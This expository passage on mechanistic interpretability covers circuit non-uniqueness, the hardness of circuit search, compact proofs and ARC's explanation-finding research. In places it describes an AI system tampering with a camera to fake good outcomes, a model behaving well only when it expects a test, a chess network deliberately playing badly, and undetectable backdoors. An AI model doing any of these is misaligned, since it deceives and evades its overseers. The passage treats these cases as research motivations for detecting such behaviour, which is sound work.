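In 2025 Méloux and colleagues looked for multiple valid explanations of small networks trained on toy tasks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, notes that every candidate explanation can be listed for networks of this size. The team counted a circuit as valid if it reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and an algorithm as valid if it correctly predicted the effects of interventions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they found several perfect circuits, several interpretations of each circuit and several valid algorithms, and that the number of valid explanations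 grew dramatically with network size. In statistical terms, the explanation was not *identifiable*, meaning the evidence didn't determine it uniquely.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports structurally different circuits that implement the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It leaves open whether this also happens with circuits made of learned features. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so different circuits for the same behaviour are not always equally good explanations of it.

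### How far interventions narrow the choice

Patching a value from a run on one input into a run on another, also called an *interchange intervention*, can rule out some explanations. In the small XOR network, a researcher could copy $h_1$ from the run on (1, 0), where it is 1, into the run on (0, 1), where $h_2$ is 1. The answer should then be "true" if the output step is OR and "false" if it is XOR. The network outputs 2, which counts as true, so the XOR explanation is wrong.

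*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that identifiability depends on both the network and the questions an explanation has to answer. If at least one candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect candidates. A researcher who tests a circuit only by ablating everything outside it asks fewer questions than one who also swaps values between inputs, and should expect more circuits to pass.

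How many experiments would it take to settle a claim? He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (a different team from the one behind Lorsa), give a lower bound on the average number of trials:

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of confirming a false claim. $D^*$ is the information each trial provides, under the best mix of experiments, for distinguishing the network's mechanism from the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, for example, the bound is about 300 trials. If $D^* = 0$, no number of trials can establish the claim. This happens when two networks compute the same function and the experimenter sees only their outputs.

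He, Wu and colleagues tested claims about how many attention heads are enough to carry an answer. A set of heads counts as enough if replacing its activations with those from another prompt changes the answer to match that prompt in more than a chosen share of cases. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and 89% of the certificates took about as much work as they had predicted.

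Their results also show that a smallest circuit can be unique. In each of five models that shared GPT-2 small's architecture and differed only in their random seed, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough for the Mary-and-John task. GPT-2 small needed three heads. But the count depends on the threshold. At 95%, models that differed only in their seed needed two or three heads, and in one model the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. The certificates establish that certain heads are enough, but not what those heads compute.

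Claims about what the parts compute need an additional assumption. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher has to choose a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed in each layer, every algorithm for a task passes all interchange tests on every network that meets these conditions:

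- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, both XOR formulas would pass on the same network, provided it had enough layers and neurons. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps between Pythia models and a simple algorithm for the Mary-and-John task. The algorithm perfectly predicted the effects of interventions even in models with random weights, which couldn't solve the task.

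The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Constructing it takes perfect information about the network, which Sutter and colleagues describe as extreme overfitting, and nothing guarantees that a researcher could learn the map from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The result doesn't carry over to linear maps, and dictionary features are linear directions, so it doesn't make attribution graphs meaningless. But it does mean that evidence from interventions is only as good as the assumption that the network stores its concepts linearly.

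Redundancy causes a different problem. If a network has several pathways that could each produce the answer, an experiment on one may reveal nothing about the others. Yavuz looked for signs of redundancy in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions that require two facts. One question links *The Lion King* to Simba and Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first fact alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to that simpler question (such as "Simba") to the answer to the original one (such as "Scar"). Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

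Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer, so a diagram of either could have passed as the explanation. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the results.

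However, these subsets are enough to change the answer, which is easier than computing it. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was just disruption. The experiment is stronger evidence for several ways to divert the model than for several complete mechanisms that find the answer.

### What simplicity and usefulness add

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) develops criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. Simplicity doesn't help choose between the XOR formulas, because each uses three operations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also notes that Méloux and colleagues' networks still had many incompatible circuits that were both faithful and minimal.

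Choosing the smallest circuit can also give an odd result. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network with two inputs and six parts:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

The network combines all six with XOR. Since any value XORed with itself gives 0, the duplicates cancel and the output is always $x_2$. The smallest circuit is $v_1$ alone. But $v_2$ and $v_4$ together also give $x_2$, as do three other pairs, so there are five circuits from which no part can be removed without changing the output. Although $v_1$ is enough to produce the output, removing $v_2$ from the full network changes it to $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. The smallest circuit therefore leaves out four parts that each affect the output, and it would badly mislead someone who planned to edit the network.

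*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what they want to do with the explanation. Someone who wants to make a crude intervention needs less detail than someone who wants a guarantee. A researcher can choose among explanations by how much each helps with the task at hand, but this doesn't show that the chosen explanation is the only correct one. Someone with a different purpose may have good reason to choose another.

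### How many checks a search needs

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how computationally hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons. It defines each goal as a *query*, a precise problem that an algorithm could solve. For example, given a network, an input and a number $k$, does the network contain a circuit of at most $k$ neurons that gives the same output on that input? A stricter query requires the circuit to match the network on every input.

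Checking one proposed circuit on one input is quick, but 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Many of the queries are *NP-hard*, so no algorithm can answer them efficiently on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Queries about all inputs can be harder still, because even checking one circuit may require a search through the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many of the queries are also hard to approximate.

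Asking for less does help. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards for a minimal circuit, which the six-part network illustrates:

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
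| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | $v_1$ |

Adolfi and colleagues show how to find a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search. If a network's parts are removed one at a time in a fixed order, some single removal must break the circuit, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. The algorithm tests the halfway point, continues in whichever half must contain such a removal, and repeats. For a million parts this takes about 20 checks, whereas Hadad and colleagues' method for local minimality can take on the order of a trillion. But the quick result may be of little use, since in the six-part example the entire network already qualifies.

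If adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, every locally minimal circuit also meets the stronger standard of subset-minimality. The six-part network doesn't satisfy this condition, because $v_1$ works alone but stops working when $v_2$ is added.

Each check can also take a lot of computation. Researchers usually compare a circuit with its network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used software that proves the two stay close over a continuous range of inputs. On small image models, circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input, while theirs were guaranteed to stay close to it across the range.

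Researchers can still compute an attribution graph with one backward pass per target and some matrix algebra. The hardness results rule out a quick procedure that always finds the smallest faithful circuit. They describe the worst case, which may involve networks that encode difficult puzzles and don't resemble a trained model. Training may leave regularities that make the search easier, and some researchers argue that the amount of computation used in training limits how hard the search can be.

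Adolfi and colleagues found that many circuit-search queries remain hard even when features such as the network's depth are limited. Researchers make an exhaustive search feasible by restricting the candidates first. For example, He, Wu and colleagues computed the exact effect of every subset of the 14 most influential heads in each of their GPT-2 models, which is only 16,384 subsets per model. A search like this can't find a circuit that depends on a head outside the list. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a network with hidden behaviour that no efficient search can find, even with full access to the weights.

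### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

An explanation of how a network works should make it easier to prove that the network performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to score explanations. They use an explanation to construct a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some figure. The explanation scores well if the figure is high and the proof takes little computation.

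Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers, and the attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The head copies whatever it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

Without any explanation, proving the model's accuracy requires running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A proof that uses the structure of the attention head takes less computation. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the original sequence, so the proof checks only the simpler ones. More compact proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

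| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

Using the head's structure cuts the computation by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The next step cuts the computation by a factor of only 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The score therefore identifies a best explanation only if someone decides how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in computation. But explanations that match the network do tend to score better. Among proofs that treat attention as depending on size alone, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention came closer to doing so.

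The guarantee weakens because of what the explanation leaves out. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it can add its errors back at their recorded values. A proof about every input has to assume the most damaging values for the unexplained parts. Suppose 100 small errors each change a logit by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 1. If the proof can't rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 10, which could easily change the answer.

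This ruined some of the proofs. One version simplified the direct path from the last number to the output and guaranteed 63% accuracy. A cruder bound on the leftover error lowered that guarantee to 0.0003%. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

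These models are far simpler than the ones researchers want to trace. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to an MLP, aiming to bound its behaviour without running it on every input. For an MLP with 65,000 weights and 10,000 possible inputs, this would take tens of thousands of operations rather than hundreds of millions. A language model has many layers, and leftover errors can build up across them. In real networks these errors often stay small, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for this.

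## Whether explanations can be found as cheaply as the model itself

The hardness results in the last section apply to a search for an explanation that starts from a finished network. Training is also a search, and the search for an explanation could run alongside it, recording each piece of structure as it forms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, is pursuing the hypothesis that this second search needs about as much computation as training. Unlike the researchers who draw attribution graphs, ARC doesn't require the explanation to be readable by a person.

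### A search that runs alongside training

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Paul Christiano describes a model that predicts what a camera will record and often predicts a smiling face. The model may expect a person to be standing there, or it may expect someone to tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a person. The predictions look the same either way, and ARC wants explanations specific enough to distinguish the two cases.

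If a single neuron represented whether a person was present, explaining the prediction would mostly mean finding that neuron. Christiano doesn't expect the representation to be that simple, but even if it is a direction or some nonlinear function of the model's activity, any method that explains the prediction still has to find it.

A *heuristic explanation*, in ARC's sense, is an argument in a formal language from which software can estimate what a network will do. It is weaker than a proof because it may assume that two quantities are unrelated when nothing suggests a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number $n$, about one number in $\ln n$ is prime. If a number being prime were unrelated to the number 2 above it being prime, about one number in $(\ln n)^2$ would start such a pair, which adds up to infinitely many pairs.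 Similar assumptions would help with the leftover errors that ruined some of Gross and colleagues' proofs, because a heuristic argument can treat the errors' signs as random instead of assuming the worst case.

Nobody has yet built a complete formal language for such explanations, or a score that measures how good one is. With both, finding an explanation would become a search with a computable objective, like training. Christiano's simplest hope was that an explanation would need no more numbers than the model, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion. Size matters because it determines how long a random search takes. Finding a 20-bit model this way takes about a million tries, and so does finding a 20-bit explanation.

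Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument has to work at each step. Given a good explanation of the current model, updating the explanation should take a change no larger than the one training just made to the model. Christiano thinks this could probably extend to gradient descent, the method that real training uses, but that case is harder to analyse. The comparison also assumes that scoring a candidate explanation takes about as much computation as scoring a candidate model.

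Watching the training may also be necessary because a finished network's weights could be scrambled. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm could learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, concedes that weights scrambled in this way would defeat any analysis of the finished network in the worst case. Recording structure as training creates it might avoid the problem, but a company couldn't apply this method to a model it had already trained, and might have to train a new one from scratch.

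### Explanations longer than the rules

Explanations are not always smaller than models. Christiano's counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

Suppose someone starts the Game of Life from random cells and watches two distant places, A and B. Activity at A is followed by activity at B, after a fixed delay, much more often than by chance. *Gliders*, patterns of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid, cause this correlation, but they aren't written into the rules. Christiano estimates that the rules take about 200 bits to express, while some correlations might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can therefore be arbitrarily longer than the system it explains.

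The explanation can still be easy to find. Gliders cause a noticeable correlation only if the grid is large enough for them to arise often by chance. Suppose that a random patch of cells turns into a glider one time in a million (an invented figure). A simulation with 100 million patches then produces about 100 gliders. Trying random patches one at a time would turn up a glider after about a million tries, which is 1% of the simulation's work. If gliders arose one time in a trillion, this search would take far more work than the simulation, but the simulation would rarely contain a glider, so there would be no noticeable correlation to explain.

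The search also has to recognise that the glider explains the correlation, so it still needs a way to score explanations. Gradient descent can also assemble mechanisms that would almost never arise by chance. For those, ARC relies on searching for explanations alongside training, while the glider argument covers structure that appears when the model runs. Christiano combines the two in his conjecture that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. In 2022 he considered this plausible and knew of no clear counterexample.

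### Telling two mechanisms apart

A related conjecture, which Christiano calls the *tractability of discrimination*, does not involve explanations. It is that if a model can predict the consequences of actions in detail, there is an efficient way to find a test that separates actions that keep people safe from those that only make the camera show safe people.

Suppose an AI system searches for actions after which the camera will show a good outcome. If protecting people keeps getting harder, most of the actions it finds will eventually involve tampering. Without an efficient test for tampering, even perfect labels for past actions wouldn't be enough to train a system to recognise it. Christiano suggests that, in a sense, the model itself then wouldn't "know" that it is tampering.

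The best test case ARC had found comes from prime numbers. Fermat's test divides $a^{n-1}$ by $n$, where $a$ is a positive whole number smaller than $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always 1. For $n = 15$ and $a = 2$, the remainder of $2^{14}$ is 4, so 15 isn't prime.

A few composite numbers, the *Carmichael numbers*, pass anyway. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. If $a$ shares no factor with 561, then $a^2$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, as does $a^{10}$ when divided by 11 and $a^{16}$ when divided by 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and therefore also when divided by 561.

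A number can pass the test because it is prime or because several coincidences line up, and the result is the same either way. Someone who defined "prime" as passing the test, then searched for a passing number with some other property rare among primes, might well find a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for good camera images can end up tampering.

This isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, because mathematicians know efficient tests that Carmichael numbers don't fool. But they found those tests by studying primes in particular. For neural networks, researchers would need a general procedure that could mechanically turn Fermat's test, and an explanation of why numbers usually pass it, into a correct primality test. Christiano proposed looking for such a procedure, and for other cases where two mechanisms might be hard to tell apart.

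If the search for explanations fails, that would probably affect other kinds of interpretability too, because ARC asks for less than most researchers do. Its explanations can be as large as the network and impossible for a person to follow. If finding any explanation is intractable, finding a short and readable one should be at least as hard. But if the search fails because ARC's formal language excludes arguments that people would rightly accept, only the formal part of its plan would be threatened. A failure in the worst case would also not rule out methods that usually work, which is all that the case studies with attribution graphs have claimed.

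### Whether there is always a reason to find

A search for explanations can succeed only if they exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed as an informal principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, states this as a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, computations in which every step can be undone. The circuit maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. The coincidence, $P$, is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

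With $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The probability of there being none is roughly $e^{-1024}$, or 1 in $10^{445}$. Yet some circuits have the property for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

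The conjecture is that an efficient checking program exists that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property $P$, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as the explanation. The tolerance for mistakes matters because changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Neyman's choice of property also matters. ARC's first version used circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could handle those without any explanation by trying a few random inputs. With $P$, inputs that violate the property are so rare for large $n$ that sampling may never find one.

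ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and its confidence in its plans depends partly on the conjecture. But according to a note on the forum copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC hadn't worked on it directly for a while. Nobody seems to have proved or refuted it so far. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, since they probably can't rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger ones. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) restates the conjecture for neural networks without claiming that it is true or false.

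Mathematics also has a possible exception in the Hadamard conjecture. Under this conjecture, certain square grids of 1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason and didn't find one. Even if every coincidence has a short explanation, we would still need a way to find it.

### Facts with no cause inside the network

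David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, examined the obstacles to its plans in a series of posts. His greatest concern was *empirical regularities*, facts that a network has learned from data and that nothing else in the network explains. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of an election and the events that led up to it, all of which happened outside the network. A trace can find the weights that store this association, but no deeper reason for it within GPT-2.

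The search therefore needs a rule for when to stop. If the rule is too loose, "the model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to" might also count as a brute fact about the data. The explanation would then leave out whether the model behaves well only because it expects a test, which is what ARC most wants to know.

If the rule is too strict, the search may waste computation. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. A search that rewards good explanations might therefore work on rediscovering Newton's theory, which the network never used. There is no limit to this extra work, since finding every explanation the network lacks could take far more computation than training did. Rewarding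 the search only for finding causes the network actually used would avoid this problem, but Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define those causes precisely enough.

ARC considered using a *catastrophe detector*, a slow but trusted system for judging whether an action would be disastrous, to focus the search for explanations. Researchers would join the detector to the network and explain why the combination rarely outputs "catastrophe". They could then ignore anything that doesn't affect that output, much as a trace from one logit ignores unrelated features. But Matolcsi reported that there was no method for sending the signal about what matters back through the detector. An attribution graph does something similar for one prompt, with the attention patterns frozen. ARC's version would have to cover every input the network might receive, and the detector could itself be a language model reasoning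 at length.

Matolcsi put the chance of the full plan working at close to zero. His former colleagues usually said 10 to 20%.

### Competing with random sampling

During 2025, ARC adopted a more measurable goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, also by Neyman, proposes the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that software with the right explanation of a network can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as someone who spends the same computing time running it on random inputs. The estimator $\mathbb{G}$ has to satisfy

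$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

where $M_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $\pi$ is the explanation, $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a randomly chosen question about the network. The estimator can take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it has the time of 100 runs and has to be as accurate, on average, as 100 random samples. The questions are random because otherwise the explanation could simply state the answer.

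The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC hasn't managed to define exactly. Roughly, it may never extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits, its average output is estimated as 0 by a crude argument, and all of the 100 inputs checked give 1. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return $100/2^n$, which is almost 0 for large $n$. If the network always outputs 1, that estimate is badly wrong until the estimator is given an explanation of why. An attribution graph can use error nodes to add back what it leaves unexplained, but this estimator has no recorded answer from which to compute such a correction.

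In another of Neyman's examples, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a crude argument gives an estimate of 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 random samples. The explanation might be that only the first 10 bits matter, and the estimator would then get the exact figure by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits. The explanation doesn't need to include a reason for the 49%, because that figure is due to chance and the estimator can compute it.

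Structure helps most when estimating the probability of rare events. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by sampling whole runs would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million samples in total, provided that the explanation is right that the conditions are independent.

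ARC restates Christiano's original bet in a version it calls "train and explain". For any training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that tracks the training, takes at most a constant factor longer and produces a good enough $\pi$. If the two took equally long, training and explaining a model would take twice as much computation as training alone.

ARC's 2026 reply to the stopping problem builds on this setup. ARC no longer accepts brute facts in purely computational settings such as chess, where it once thought it might have to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" without further explanation. It now wants an estimator to work out how much losing the queen lowers a particular chess network's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out games for the same amount of time would. A single explanation, about as large as the network, should cover everything the network learned.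 The estimator would handle the endless unstructured details, working out more of them as it gets more compute, so nobody would have to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation.

ARC accepts facts without explanation only if they are about the data. An estimator can't deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so someone has to measure it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* defends this exception by arguing that training may have shaped the network to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped the data in that way. ARC also prefers simple facts to complicated ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it wouldn't qualify.

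This is a reasonable answer to the question of where to stop, but it makes the rest of the task harder because the explanation now has to cover the whole network. A smaller part of the effort problem also remains, since researchers still have to choose which facts about the data to learn. ARC aims to learn roughly the same facts as the model, but this approach is untested.

If ARC succeeded, its software's output would look very different from an attribution graph. If a chess network deliberately played badly in some positions, the software would give a lower estimate of the chance of winning in those positions, but it would never report that the bad play was deliberate.

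### What ARC has managed so far

ARC's clearest results concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a wide, untrained multilayer perceptron without running it on any inputs. In both theory and experiment, the method needs substantially less computation than sampling.

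The method, *cumulant propagation*, carries a statistical description of the activity from layer to layer. For example, if a neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, then the weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The average of its positive part, which is what a ReLU outputs, is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. Averaging 100 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.3. In later layers the activity no longer follows a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks correlations between neurons, including those among three or more at once. Tracking more of these takes longer but gives a better estimate.

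ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports estimating rare outputs and training a network against such estimates. Related methods compete with sampling on other random problems, such as estimating the probability that a random logical formula is true.

These are real advances, but they don't test the disputed part of the bet. A random network hasn't learned anything, so its explanation can be empty and there is nothing to search for. The results do provide a baseline. If a trained network's behaviour is far from what the method predicts for a random one, an explanation has to account for the difference.

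*Competing with sampling* describes a first attempt to handle training, using a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work there, because the correlations it ignores may be the largest ones. ARC instead used an explanation made of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial, and believed it could learn them during training. The problem of efficiently turning those coefficients into an estimate was still unsolved in 2025, and even a full solution would cover only a very narrow case.

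*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that, by June 2026, ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. It calls continued failure on small examples a "huge red flag". It also reports that the original hope of detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason had not become a well-defined conjecture, and ARC had mostly set that work aside. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates, but the contest is also for random networks.

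Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. A promising result would be an explanation of a trained network that lets an estimator outperform sampling and takes about as much compute to find as the network took to train.
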